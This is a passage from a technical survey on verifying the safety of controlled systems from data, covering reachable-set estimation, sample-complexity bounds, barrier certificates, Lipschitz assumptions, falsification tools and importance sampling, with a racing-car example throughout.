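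They tested this on five simulated systems with 3 to 28 state variables, over 100 to 400 steps. With 100 calibration runs each, computing the sets took between 0.3 and 21 seconds. The sets contained every test run for four systems and 99.5 percent of test runs for the largest, where the target was 95 percent. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, the calculation took 0.7 seconds and produced smaller sets than network verification alone, which took 36 minutes.

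On the four smaller systems, the target was 99 percent coverage on average. With 100 calibration runs, the threshold is the largest of the 100 scores, and about 37 percent of possible calibration sets would give error limits with a true miss rate above 1 percent. The results also cover only one kind of controller, a linear one that Nath and colleagues design with the Koopman model to follow reference trajectories. In two of the five tests, a trained neural network supplied those references but did not steer the system directly.

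### Why 99.9 percent coverage can miss a distant region

The guarantees so far limit how often a run leaves the estimated set, but not how far outside it the run can go. Suppose 99.9 percent of the car's runs end within 0.5 m of the centre line. In the other 0.1 percent, a wheel clips a seam in the floor and the car ends 1.2 m from the line, beyond the 1 m limit. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 m covers 99.9 percent of runs and doesn't touch the unsafe region, yet the car can reach that region. If the team drives 1,000 runs, there is a 37 percent chance that none hits the seam.

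The 99.9 percent claim is correct and may be all the team needs. But if an operator later starts the car in line with the seam every time, the rare outcome will happen on most runs.

The Hausdorff distance measures this geometric error. It is the smallest number r such that every reachable state is within r of the estimated set, and every state in the estimated set is within r of a reachable one. In the example it is 0.7 m. Liu and colleagues ask under what conditions runs can make this distance small, and how many runs that takes.

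### Conditions for geometric accuracy

Their system follows dx/dt = F(x), with n state variables and no random disturbance. A car with a fixed controller fits this form if nothing else disturbs it. The analysis has four conditions:

- The starting set has the same volume as an n-dimensional ball of radius R.
- It has no thin spikes. Every point of the set, including its edge, belongs to a ball of radius r₀ that lies entirely inside the set. (The formal condition, "positive reach" of the set's complement, is slightly stronger.)
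- F has Lipschitz constant L. Two runs that start a distance d apart are then at most e^(LT) · d apart at time T.
- The sampling density is at least ρ times the uniform density everywhere in the starting set, with ρ between 0 and 1.

Together these ensure that every part of the reachable set has a reasonable chance of producing a sample. All starts within e^(−LT) · r of a given start lead to end states within r of its own. The second condition ensures that enough of those starts are in the starting set, and the fourth that random sampling will find them. Every ball of radius r around a reachable state therefore receives a new end state with probability at least

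ρ · (e^(−LT) · r / 2R)^n.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues violated the last condition by letting the density fall towards zero at the edge of a disc. With a million uniform samples, the Christoffel estimate had an error of 0.007. When the density fell with the fourth power of the distance to the edge, the error was 0.18, although both distributions covered the same disc.

### How many samples are enough, and how many are necessary

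For the upper bound, Liu and colleagues cover the reachable set with balls of radius r/2. If each ball contains at least one sample, every reachable state is within r of a sample. With confidence 1 − δ, this happens if

N ≥ (4^n · e^(nLT) · R^n / (ρ · r^n)) · [ln(8^n · e^(nLT) · R^n / r^n) + ln(1/δ)].

This guarantees only that the estimate comes close to every reachable state. For full Hausdorff accuracy, the estimate must also not extend too far beyond the reachable set. If the reachable set is a ring, the convex hull of the samples fills in the hole, and taking more samples doesn't correct this.

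The lower bound applies to every possible estimator that uses independent end states. If

N < (e^(nLT) · R^n / (2^(n+1) · r^n)) · ln(1/(2δ)),

then for any estimator there is a system satisfying the conditions on which its Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. (The theorem also requires r₀ to be at most R/4, and r to be small compared with e^(LT) · r₀.)

For LT = 1, R = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound gives:

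| State variables | Minimum number of runs | Time at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39,000 | 27 days |
| 5 | 534,000 | 1 year |
| 8 | 1.3 billion | 2,500 years |

In four dimensions, the lower bound is (e⁴ × 10⁴ / 2⁵) × ln 10 = 17,062 × 2.303, or about 39,000 runs. Doubling the horizon to LT = 2 multiplies this by e⁴, or about 55, and multiplies the eight-dimensional figure by almost 3,000. The upper bound for four dimensions, with uniform sampling, is about 3.4 billion runs. The two bounds grow in nearly the same way with accuracy and horizon, but they are too far apart to use for planning a test programme.

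The proof of the lower bound uses two systems that are hard to tell apart. Both have the dynamics F(x) = Lx, which moves everything away from the origin. Both start from a large ball with a small hole in it, and they differ only in where the hole is. By time T each hole has grown to a radius slightly greater than 2r, so no single estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. The systems can be told apart only if a sample lands where one of them has its hole. In eight dimensions, with the figures above, each run has about a one in 1.2 billion chance of this.

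This proof has limited relevance to safety. An estimate that fills in the hole is wrong by the Hausdorff measure, but it misses no reachable state, so a safety check based on it would at worst raise a false alarm. The two systems also differ only in their starting sets, which a test team normally knows, so the proof doesn't show how many runs are necessary when only the dynamics are unknown.

The two-systems argument suggests that the dependence on dimension would remain. If the unknown map has Lipschitz constant L, a local bump in it could push the edge of the reachable set outwards by r and still fit inside a ball of starting states of radius about r/L. The fraction of the starting set inside that ball shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables.

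### Robot arms and targeted sampling

Liu and colleagues also tested whether using earlier results to choose the starting states helps. They simulated robot arms with two, three and four links for one second under a tracking controller, and estimated the reachable set by the convex hull of the end states. One method drew the starting states uniformly. The other, called adversarial sampling, repeatedly moved them in the direction that pushed new end states away from those already collected.

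They then plotted the logarithm of the Hausdorff error against the logarithm of the number of samples. A slope of −0.5 would mean that four times as many samples halve the error. The actual slopes were much flatter:

| State variables | Slope, uniform | Samples to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Samples to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.28 | 12 times as many | −0.35 | 7 times as many |
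| 6 | −0.21 | 27 times as many | −0.27 | 13 times as many |
| 8 | −0.17 | 65 times as many | −0.22 | 23 times as many |

With 3,000 samples, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39 percent for the two-link arm and 31 percent for the four-link arm. With fewer than about ten samples, it sometimes increased the error because it concentrated on a few extreme directions. It reduces the number of samples needed in every dimension tested, but that number still rises with dimension.

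Adversarial sampling has two drawbacks for black-box analysis. First, it requires knowing how a small change in the starting state affects the end state. A differentiable simulator can calculate this, but estimating it for a real car would take extra runs. Second, its runs aren't independent, so they can't be used to derive a failure bound.

For the same reason, the lower bound doesn't apply to adversarial sampling. The robot-arm slopes are evidence that the difficulty persists, but they cover only one method and three arms. The analysis also excludes systems where someone can freely choose the control inputs during the run, because the reachable set then combines the results of many possible input sequences.

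The lower bound is a worst case over all systems that satisfy the conditions, so a particular system may need far fewer runs. The exponential growth with the horizon comes from dynamics that spread nearby states apart in every direction, whereas a good controller brings them closer together. With the tracking controller, the error for the robot arms grew only slowly as the simulation time increased. Liu and colleagues explain that the number of runs needed for a particular system depends on how much its dynamics expand volumes in the state space, which can be much less than L allows. The states of the toy car with F(e) = 0.9e get closer together at every step, so 20 well-spread starting states locate the edges of its reachable set more accurately after ten steps than after one.

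## Extending safety conclusions to states that were never sampled

A team may want to show that the car is safe from every state in a region, including states where no run began, which is a stronger claim than a bound on random runs. The two-systems argument rules out proving this from data alone, so every such claim needs an assumption about F, the closed-loop map. Samari and colleagues sort the guarantees in this literature by whether they rest on statistics, a Lipschitz constant, or some other known structure such as monotone or polynomial dynamics.

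### Barrier certificates from recorded transitions

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that proves safety without computing any trajectories. For a system without random disturbances, it has to satisfy three inequalities:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed initial state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x

B is at or below zero at the start of a run and never rises, so the run can't reach an unsafe state, where B is positive, however long it lasts. For the toy car with F(e) = 0.9e, B(e) = |e| − 0.8 works. B is at most −0.2 when the car starts within 0.6 m of the centre line, it is above 0.2 when the car is more than 1 m from the line, and each step lowers it by 0.1|e|.

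Only the last inequality involves F, and only through the next state. Each recorded transition from x to x⁺ therefore gives one requirement, B(x⁺) ≤ B(x), and the analyst needs no equation for F. If B is a weighted sum of fixed functions, each requirement is a linear inequality in the weights, and a standard solver can handle thousands of them.

If the solver finds no certificate, the analyst can't conclude whether the system is safe. If it finds one, the inequality holds at the recorded states, but the analyst still has to show that it holds between them.

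### The grid argument

Suppose the condition has the form g(x) ≥ 0, and g has Lipschitz constant L. The analyst divides the region into cells and tests the centre of each. Inside a cell of radius r, g can fall below its value at the centre by at most L·r. If g is at least L·r at every centre, it is non-negative throughout the region.

The inequality B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) doesn't suit this test because a toy car on the centre line stays there, so B doesn't fall, and no grid is fine enough for a margin of zero. Safety only requires that the car never leaves the set where B ≤ 0, which gives g(e) = 0.8 − |F(e)| for offsets up to 0.8 m. This g is never below 0.08. If F has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so does g, and cells with a radius of 4 cm are small enough. Twenty readings, 8 cm apart, are then enough to prove, with no violation probability or confidence level attached, that a car starting within 0.8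 m of the centre line stays within that distance forever.

With more state variables, the number of cells grows very quickly. Scale each variable to run from 0 to 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable (the maximum norm), so that a cell is a small cube whose radius is half its width. Let L = 5 and let the smallest margin be 0.05. The radius can then be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01, the width is 0.02, and each axis needs 50 cells:

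| State variables | Cells | Time at 100 transitions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 17 hours |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 36 days |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 12,400 years |

These times exclude the time needed to place the car in each starting state. Halving the margin doubles the number of cells per axis, which multiplies the total for eight variables by 256. The analyst also has to measure L and the cells in the same norm. If 5 is a bound for straight-line distance, the radius to use is half the cell's diagonal, and eight variables need 142 cells per axis, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ in total. The minimax bound for reachable sets also grows exponentially with dimension.

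Some safe systems need a looser certificate because B may rise for a step or two, as when a car swings past the centre line before settling. Samari and colleagues describe k-inductive barrier certificates, which permit up to k − 1 limited rises as long as B is no higher at the end of any k consecutive steps than at the start. Checking this on a grid can take many more cells. The map over three steps can have a Lipschitz constant of 5³ = 125 instead of 5, and each axis would then need at least 1,250 cells.

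Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the amount of data by adapting the test to each cell. They use the sampled states as the corners of triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) and make the barrier W linear on each one. At every corner x of triangle i, with recorded next state x⁺, they require

W(x⁺) − γᵢ·W(x) + b·L·cᵢ < 0,

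where b limits the slope of W, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, cᵢ is the size of the triangle and γᵢ is a non-negative number that the optimiser chooses. Since W is linear on the triangle, only W(x⁺) needs an allowance for the states between the corners. Where W is negative, setting γᵢ to zero asks only that the next state stay inside the safe set. Where W is positive, a large γᵢ effectively switches the condition off. The optimiser finds the barrier and the safe set together, and the method can ask for more samples where they would enlarge the set. The demonstrations use two-dimensional systems.

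### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Strong and colleagues assume a known L and call this reasonable because many methods exist for estimating it from data. But an estimate is not a bound. For any two recorded transitions without measurement error, the slope

|F(x) − F(y)| / |x − y|

is at most L, so the largest slope in the data is a lower bound on L. The grid argument needs an upper bound.

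In the toy car example, the slope between any two of the 20 readings is exactly 0.9. A cautious analyst doubles this to 1.8, and the certificate passes. But, as in the earlier example with 13 readings, a map with a slope of 10 could peak between two readings and send the car past the 1 m limit. The certificate would then be false, even though every recorded margin is positive and every residual is zero. Only transitions from the steep part of the map, which the grid missed, could expose the error.

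Estimation methods replace the missing bound with another assumption:

- **A safety factor.** The analyst multiplies the largest observed slope by a number greater than one and assumes that the number is large enough.
- **Extreme-value statistics.** A method that Wood and Zhang published in 1996 collects the largest slope from each of many random batches, fits a distribution with an upper end point to these maxima and takes the end point as L. This assumes that the steepest slopes belong to the same pattern as the ones in the sample. If the steep region takes up a millionth of the state space, 10,000 random states miss it with 99 percent probability, and the fit contains no trace of it.
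- **A bound on curvature.** If the slope of the toy car's map can change by at most 5 per metre, readings 10 cm apart with a slope of 0.9 between them limit the true slope there to 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. That is a real upper bound, but somebody has to supply the 5.

Noise can instead make the estimated slope too high. If position readings are off by up to 1 mm, two starts 1 mm apart can show a slope of almost 3 when the true slope is 0.9. An analyst with the controller's weights can bound the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network by multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer. This bound is valid but often very loose, and it doesn't cover the car's dynamics.

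It is useful to report a grid certificate with the largest L for which it would still hold. Each cell's limit on L is the margin at its centre divided by its radius, and the smallest of these limits applies to the whole grid. For the toy car, it is 0.116/0.04 = 2.9, from the outermost cells. An engineer who knows the machine can then judge whether a slope above 2.9 is physically plausible, instead of trusting an estimate of L.

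### Discrepancy functions and DryVR

Multiplying a one-step constant over a long run usually exaggerates how far apart two runs can get. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DryVR*, a verification tool for automotive systems, learn the spread over the whole run directly from simulations. A discrepancy function limits the distance between two runs by their starting distance and the elapsed time. In its simplest form,

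distance at time t ≤ K · e^(γt) · (distance at the start).

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line. For each pair of simulated runs and each time t, the tool divides the distance between the runs at t by their initial distance and takes the logarithm. It then fits a line, ln K + γt, above all these points. To check a set of initial states, the tool covers the set with cells, simulates one run from the centre of each, and surrounds that run with a tube whose radius is the cell radius times K·e^(γt). If a tube touches the unsafe set, the tool divides the cell and repeats the check on the smaller cells.

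A discrepancy function can be far less pessimistic than a one-step constant. With the earlier constant of 1.1 per step, the bound on the distance between runs grows 13,000-fold in 100 steps. If the runs spread by a factor of three at first and then draw together by 2 percent a step, the discrepancy function bounds their distance after 100 steps at 3 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.4, times the initial distance.

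The fitted line is still a statistical result. It has two adjustable numbers, so with 3,000 independent pairs of runs, the scenario formula gives 95 percent confidence that at most 0.16 percent of new random pairs exceed it. But the tubes are valid only if no pair in the cell exceeds it. Runs from a small ball of starts could diverge and exceed the line while adding almost nothing to the overall fraction of violations, and those starts would lie inside a tube that the tool had declared safe. DryVR learns a Lipschitz constant instead of requiring someone to supply it, and its conclusion about every start in a cell relies on that learned constant.

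### Monotone dynamics

A system is monotone if raising any of its state variables never lowers any variable at the next step. In symbols, x ≤ y in every variable implies F(x) ≤ F(y) in every variable. The toy car is monotone, so most of the grid is unnecessary. If starts at −0.6 and 0.6 m lead to −0.54 and 0.54 m, every start between −0.6 and 0.6 m must lead to a position between −0.54 and 0.54 m. Two samples therefore cover the whole interval, and no Lipschitz constant is needed.

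*Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* builds barrier certificates on this idea. For a recording y(0), y(1), y(2) and so on, let t be the last time at which y(t) is at least as large as the state x in every variable, and define

P(x) = 1/(t + 1).

P is zero if the recording stays above x forever, and a fixed number greater than one if the recording is never above x. If y(t) is above x, then y(t + 1) is above F(x) by monotonicity, so each step of the system moves t forward by at least one and P cannot rise. A matching function Q covers recordings that lie below the state. Any function B that is a sum of these functions with non-negative weights, plus a constant, therefore satisfies B(F(x)) ≤ B(x). The analyst has to check only the inequalities for the initial and unsafe states, which do not involve F. This check again involves testing boxes, which takes computing time but no further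 runs.

The method assumes that the system is monotone and that, after a recording ends, the system stays within a known distance of the last recorded state. If there are disturbances, it also needs known Lipschitz constants. In an experiment with five cooperating animal populations, a state counted as unsafe if all five were between 0.1 and 2 or all five were between 8 and 10. Using two recordings of 400 steps, a solver took 7.3 seconds to produce a certificate for all starts between 4 and 6. Both recordings began in the unsafe set, which the theory permits.

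The printed certificate fails a check by hand, however. It is

B(x) = −0.069 + 0.066·Q(x) + 0.151·P(x).

B should be positive when all five populations equal 2, because that state is unsafe. The state lies above the starting point of the lower recording, so Q is at most 1. The upper recording never drops below 2, so P is 1/401 and B is at most about −0.003. The safety claim for this example depends on these coefficients, although the theorem does not. A reviewer can find such an error without collecting data.

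The racing car is not monotone. When it is further left, a sensible controller steers it further right, so a larger offset leads to a smaller heading. Reversing the sign of the heading doesn't help, because a larger heading then leads to a smaller offset. One pair of transitions in the wrong order is enough to refute monotonicity, but data can't prove it.

### Polynomial dynamics from one trajectory

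If the analyst knows the form of the equations, a few readings can determine F everywhere. Suppose the analyst knows that the toy car follows F(e) = a·e + c·e³. The readings 0.2 → 0.18 and 0.6 → 0.54 give a = 0.9 and c = 0, so F(e) = 0.9·e at every offset.

Gardner, Nejati and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, apply this to systems of the form

dx/dt = A·M(x) + G·u,

and to their discrete-time counterparts. M(x) is a list of monomials (products of powers of the state variables) that the user chooses, u is the control input, and A and G are unknown matrices. The tool needs a single recording with more readings than there are monomials, and it checks that the recording is varied enough. Technically, the monomials evaluated along the recording must form a matrix with linearly independent rows. The tool can then write the controlled system in terms of the recorded data, without calculating A and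 G.

With five state variables and terms up to degree three, there are 55 monomials, so 56 readings could be enough, compared with 312.5 million cells for the grid. At 100 readings a second, collecting the 56 readings would take about half a second.

From this description, the tool searches for a barrier certificate and a controller together. It proves the certificate's inequalities by writing the relevant polynomials as sums of squares, which cannot be negative anywhere. The guarantee holds for unlimited time. Gardner and colleagues report applying the tool to physical benchmarks from all four classes it supports, which are linear and polynomial systems in continuous and discrete time.

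The racing team needs to check an existing neural network, but TRUST designs its own polynomial controller instead. Its equations have no noise term, and they describe the system correctly only if M(x) contains every term that matters. Recording more readings than the method needs provides a partial check on M(x), because if no coefficients fit all the readings, a term is missing.

### Kernel assumptions

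LUCID, the tool of Casablanca and colleagues, accepts random disturbances and does not require polynomial dynamics. Its barrier B is non-negative, at most η on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe states. From any state, the expected value of B may rise by at most c in one step. After T steps its average is then at most η + cT, and since B is at least 1 on any unsafe state, every allowed start satisfies

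P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (η + cT).

To estimate the expected value of B after a step from x, the tool computes a weighted sum of B at the recorded next states. The weights depend on how close each recorded starting state is to x, as measured by a Gaussian kernel. The barrier B is a sum of a few sine and cosine waves, and the highest frequency in the sum determines how far B can change between the points of a lattice, so the tool only has to check the lattice points. As with the monotone method, checking these points takes computing time but no additional data.

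The method assumes that the data are independent transitions with fully observed states, and that the expected behaviour belongs to the family of functions associated with the kernel. This family excludes some smooth functions, although Casablanca and colleagues describe it as containing all of them. Its members are too regular to be flat across one region and have a bump in another, so the assumption rules out the hidden ball of unsafe starts. But some members come very close to this shape, so a guarantee from finite data also needs a limit on how irregular the true function is. Like L, this limit does not follow from the data. The user of LUCID supplies it as a robustness radius, the distance allowed between the estimate and the truth.

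In one benchmark, a neural network steers a car that overtakes another vehicle at constant speed. After 94 minutes of computing, LUCID certified a safety probability of at least 53.66 percent over five steps. Simulations from selected starting states in the benchmarks gave about 95 to 100 percent, so the bound is loose. The certificates in the experiments also cover only the behaviour estimated from the data and don't account for how it differs from the true system.

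Longer horizons are difficult for any certificate of this form. In the tool's simplest example, η is 0.006 and c is 0.004. These values guarantee about a 93 percent probability of staying safe over 15 steps, but they give no guarantee for horizons longer than 249 steps.

### One-step certificates when no constant is known

Wu and colleagues assume no Lipschitz constant, polynomial form or kernel, and they accept a weaker conclusion. They draw N states uniformly from the safe set and record one next state x⁺ from each. They then look for a function h that is negative outside the safe set, non-negative inside it, and satisfies

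h(x⁺) ≥ γ·h(x) − ξ

for every recorded transition, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and ξ ≥ 0 is as small as possible. If ξ is zero, the procedure issues a certificate. For a function with m adjustable coefficients, the scenario theorem requires

N ≥ (2/(α₁·α₂)) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

The certificate guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, measured by volume, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂. Here δ accounts for chance in the choice of data, α₁ for where the car is, and α₂ for the disturbance during the next step.

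Wu and colleagues usually set α₁ and α₂ to 5 percent and δ to one in a million. With four coefficients, this gives the 15,053 transitions mentioned earlier. The proof first shows that a random state combined with a random disturbance violates the inequality with probability at most 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. By Markov's inequality, at most 5 percent of states can then have a 5 percent or greater chance of violating it.

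This version of the method issues a certificate exactly when no recorded transition leaves the safe set, so finding a function h adds nothing to checking the transitions directly. The permitted functions include one that is zero throughout the safe set and −1 outside it, which satisfies all the inequalities with ξ = 0 if every recorded next state is safe. No permitted function does so if any next state is unsafe, because h is negative there and γ·h(x) is not. An analyst can therefore get the same guarantee from 5,520 transitions by counting exits and applying the zero-failure formula.

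A variant handles systems that sometimes leave the safe set. It records many next states from each sampled state and fits a function h and a number λ such that the chance of a safe next step from state x is at least 1 − λ − h(x). Here h lets the bound vary with the state, which a simple count can't do. The bound again holds for all but a small fraction of states, about 5 percent in the experiments.

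Wu and colleagues tested the variant on a learned controller in CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller had to stay 5 to 15 m from another car and keep the speed difference within 20 km/h, while the leader's speed varied at random. The simpler method failed even with α₁ and α₂ at 50 percent. The variant produced bounds that averaged about 84 percent over the safe set and could not exceed 94 percent at any state. In a predator–prey model, where simulation can supply nearly exact values, the bound was 30 percent at a state with a true value of 44 percent, and 97 percent near the centre of the safe set, where no simulated step was unsafe. That model required 631 repeats from each of 27,164 states, or about 17 million transitions, so the method depends on a simulator that can restart from any state.

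### Repeating a one-step guarantee

Even a perfectly reliable guarantee of 95 percent per step is of little use for a car that takes 100 steps a second, because over one second the probability falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The analyst can lower α₂, but this requires more data. A more basic problem is that the guarantee may not be valid when applied repeatedly.

Wu and colleagues argue that the guarantee applies again at each step because, as long as the system is still in the safe set, its current state has a high probability of being one of the certified ones. They measure that probability by volume and point out that volume doesn't depend on how the system moves.

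Safety in operation, however, depends on how often the system visits the excluded states, and that depends on how it moves. A closed loop doesn't visit all parts of the safe set equally often, because a good controller brings the car from many different starts to nearly the same line, speed and heading. With five state variables, a region one-tenth as wide as the safe set in each variable takes up a hundred-thousandth of its volume. Suppose the car passes through such a region at the exit of one corner on every lap, and a seam in the floor there always pushes it over the 0.5 m limit. There is an 86 percent chance that all 15,053 uniformly drawn states miss this region. The team would then have a correct certificate, because the excluded states make up far less than 5 percent of the safe set, even though the car fails on every lap.

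Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee doesn't cover every possible trajectory. In this example, it doesn't cover any complete lap. A monitor that checks the car's state during operation can't fix this, because the certificate limits the volume of the excluded states but doesn't identify them.

Repeating the one-step argument would be valid under the extra assumption that, at every step, the car's state is at most c times as likely to lie in any given region as a uniformly drawn state. The chance of leaving the safe set would then be at most 0.0025·c at one step and at most 0.0025·c·T over T steps. With c = 1, the best possible case, the bound over T steps reaches 100 percent after 400 steps, or four seconds. In the example with the seam, c is at least 100,000 when the car passes the corner.

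The theorems also allow other sampling distributions, so the team could take one transition at a random moment from each of many independent runs. The average risk would then be over states the car visits, and multiplying it by the number of steps would give a valid bound for a whole run. But a team that has whole runs can get a much tighter bound by counting how many of them fail. In the earlier example, 3,000 clean one-minute runs gave a limit of 0.1 percent per minute. Taking one transition from each run instead gives a limit of 0.1 percent per step, which over 6,000 steps becomes a useless bound of 600 percent.

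## Searching for failures and estimating rare ones

Random test runs seldom hit a rare failure, so an analyst who has a simulator can search for one on purpose. Falsification treats a run's margin m, its lowest value of φ, as a function of everything the analyst can set, which is the initial state and the disturbances, and tries to push it below zero:

minimise m(x(0), w(0), …, w(T − 1)).

Two runs with margins of 0.40 m and 0.05 m both pass, but the second is a better place to continue searching.

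### Scoring a run

When a rule has several parts, the scores for its parts have to be combined into one. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) gives the standard definitions for doing this in signal temporal logic. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher, while "always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest.

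These combinations can hide progress toward a failure. One benchmark rule for a car with automatic transmission says that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds. The score is the larger of two numbers: how far the engine went above 3,000 rpm, and how far the speed stayed below 50. If the engine peaks at 3,500 rpm, the score is 500 at any speed, so changes in speed don't guide the search. Rescaling the variables helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing their ranges, which the analyst may not know.

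The score can also steer the search towards plausible failures. When a run fails, Corso and colleagues replace its score with the negative of the disturbances' probability density, so minimising the score further leads to the most likely failure.

### One search on the racing car

Suppose the simulator lets the team set the tyre grip in each of twelve five-second segments, between 60 and 100 percent of normal, and the starting offset, up to 0.3 m either side of the centre line. Each run then has 13 adjustable numbers. One possible search, with invented results, goes as follows:

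1. The team draws 100 settings at random and simulates them. The margins range from 0.31 m down to 0.06 m, so no run fails.
2. It keeps the ten runs with the lowest margins. Nearly all of them have low grip in the fourth segment, when the car reaches a hairpin.
3. It fits a bell curve to each of the 13 numbers in those ten runs, draws 100 new settings from the curves and simulates them. The lowest margin is now 0.01 m.
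4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. In the third batch, one run has a margin of −0.04 m, which means that the car came within 0.46 m of the boundary.
5. It repeats the failed run with the same settings and random seed, then returns the grip values to normal one at a time, keeping each change if the run still fails. Only low grip at the hairpin and a start 0.25 m to the left remain.

The last step makes the failure useful to whoever repairs the controller. The other steps are a simple form of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to the worst runs so far.

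### Comparing search methods

Optimisers choose all the settings before a run and use its score to choose the next ones. A reinforcement-learning search instead picks each disturbance during the run, in response to what the system is doing. Surrogate-based methods fit a fast-running model to earlier runs, use it to find settings that should cause a failure, and test those settings on the real system.

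*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools and plain random search in an annual competition. Each tool had ten trials per rule and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives results for two rules of the automatic-transmission benchmark, with inputs restricted to a fixed format. The first rule requires the speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds, and the second is the engine-speed rule above.

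| Tool | Kind of search | Speed rule: successes, mean runs | Engine-speed rule: successes, mean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | None | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 472 |
| ATheNA | Optimiser with a partly hand-written score | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10, 294 |
| ForeSee | Optimiser that works on one part of the rule at a time | 8 of 10, 473 | 10 of 10, 252 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 of 10, 1,132 | 6 of 10, 782 |
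| ARIsTEO | Surrogate model | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10, 982 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10, 31 | 10 of 10, 53 |
| GLLMPro | Language model proposes inputs | 10 of 10, 1 | 9 of 10, 317 |

On the second rule, random search succeeded more often than four of the guided tools, although one of them, Ψ-TaLiRo, had to split its 1,500 runs among all the model's rules. CRLFal did best overall on these two rules, with a limit of only 100 runs. It rewards its search program at each step for behaviour that contributes to breaking the rule, without waiting for a final score.

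GLLMPro, which uses a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, found a violation of the speed rule on its first run in every trial. Its prompts include the signal names "throttle" and "brake", which strongly hint at the answer, and the benchmark has been public for years. On a rule about how long the car stays in fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 runs on average, while random search needed only 48. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner.

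Surrogates can save the most runs when the dynamics are smooth. Kötz and colleagues tested their surrogate method on a magnet that a neural network keeps levitating at a chosen height. They fit another neural network to the recorded motion, convert it into an explicit formula, and compute the input that would most severely violate the rule being tested if the formula were correct. Then they try that input on the real system. If the rule holds, they add the new run to the training data and repeat the process.

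On the basic rule, the surrogate-based method of Kötz and colleagues took three runs on average. Random search in the 2024 competition took 39 or 277, depending on the input format. On the hardest rule, the surrogate-based method succeeded in six of ten trials, each limited to ten runs, while FReaK, another surrogate-based tool, succeeded in all ten with averages of 165 and 192 runs. Kötz and colleagues chose the magnet partly because it has no mode switching, which their method doesn't yet support. A car whose supervisory program switches between speed limits would be a harder case.

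### What the outcome of a search means

A failed run proves that the system that produced it can fail, but the team should check that the failure is real before relying on it. The competition's organisers check submitted violations with an independent program, and they could not confirm some from the tool FalCAuN, which ignores what happens between samples. A failure found in a surrogate has to be confirmed by running the real system, and a failure found in a simulator doesn't show that the real car can fail until someone reproduces it on the car.

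A search that finds no failure does not provide a failure probability. An optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones, so its runs are not independent draws from the declared distribution, and 1,500 of them may lie in one small part of the input space. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, note that the search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change raises the score being minimised even though a failure exists elsewhere. They steer tests towards unvisited states and measure coverage with a score that grows less when a new state resembles an old one. In their example, two well-separated states score about 2, and adding a third close to one of them raises the score to only 2.6. This coverage score can reveal neglected regions, but it is not a failure probability.

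In the 2026 competition, no tool that tried the steam-condenser benchmark, whose controller is a recurrent neural network, found a violation. The system may always meet the requirement, or the tools may all have missed a violation.

Random search is the exception, because its runs can support the zero-failure bound. If the ten random trials on the speed rule used their full budgets, they produced 15,000 runs without a violation, and the probability of failure under randomly drawn throttle and brake settings is at most 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. The bound does not cover a driver who holds the accelerator down, and the language model broke the rule in one run.

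Some tools combine a search with a probability estimate. Part-X, a variant of Ψ-TaLiRo, fits statistical models to different parts of the input space and estimates what share of the space leads to violations. For one rule about a line of five cars, its 95 percent upper limit on that share was zero, although other tools found violations. For another rule, the limit was also zero, although Part-X itself had found violations in all ten trials with the fixed input format. These limits depend on the fitted models being accurate between the samples.

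### Importance sampling

Once a search has shown where failures occur, the team can estimate how often they happen. Importance sampling draws disturbances from a distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for having done so. If p is the declared distribution, each run gets the weight p(w)/q(w), and the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · sum of p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ) over the runs that fail.

Suppose a number X describes the sideways push on the car at a corner exit. X follows a standard normal distribution, and the car fails when X is at least 4. The true failure probability is 0.0032 percent, so 10,000 ordinary runs contain 0.3 failures on average. If the team instead draws X from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half the runs fail. Each failure is weighted by e^(8 − 4X), so a failure at X = 4 has a weight of 1/2,981. With 10,000 of these runs, the typical error of the estimate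 is about 2 percent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 70 million runs to be as accurate.

Suppose the car also fails when X is −3 or lower, because the controller recovers less well on that side. These failures have a probability of 0.135 percent, which brings the total to 0.138 percent. But a draw from the distribution centred on 4 falls below −3 only about once in 800 billion runs. The team will almost certainly see failures on one side only and report a probability of 0.0032 percent, with an estimated error of about 2 percent, when the true probability is 44 times as high.

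The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions of the experiment is correct. But only about one experiment in 80 million would include a run below −3, and that run's huge weight would produce an estimated "probability" in the tens of thousands. All the other experiments would give the same reassuring estimate, so repeating the test wouldn't expose the error.

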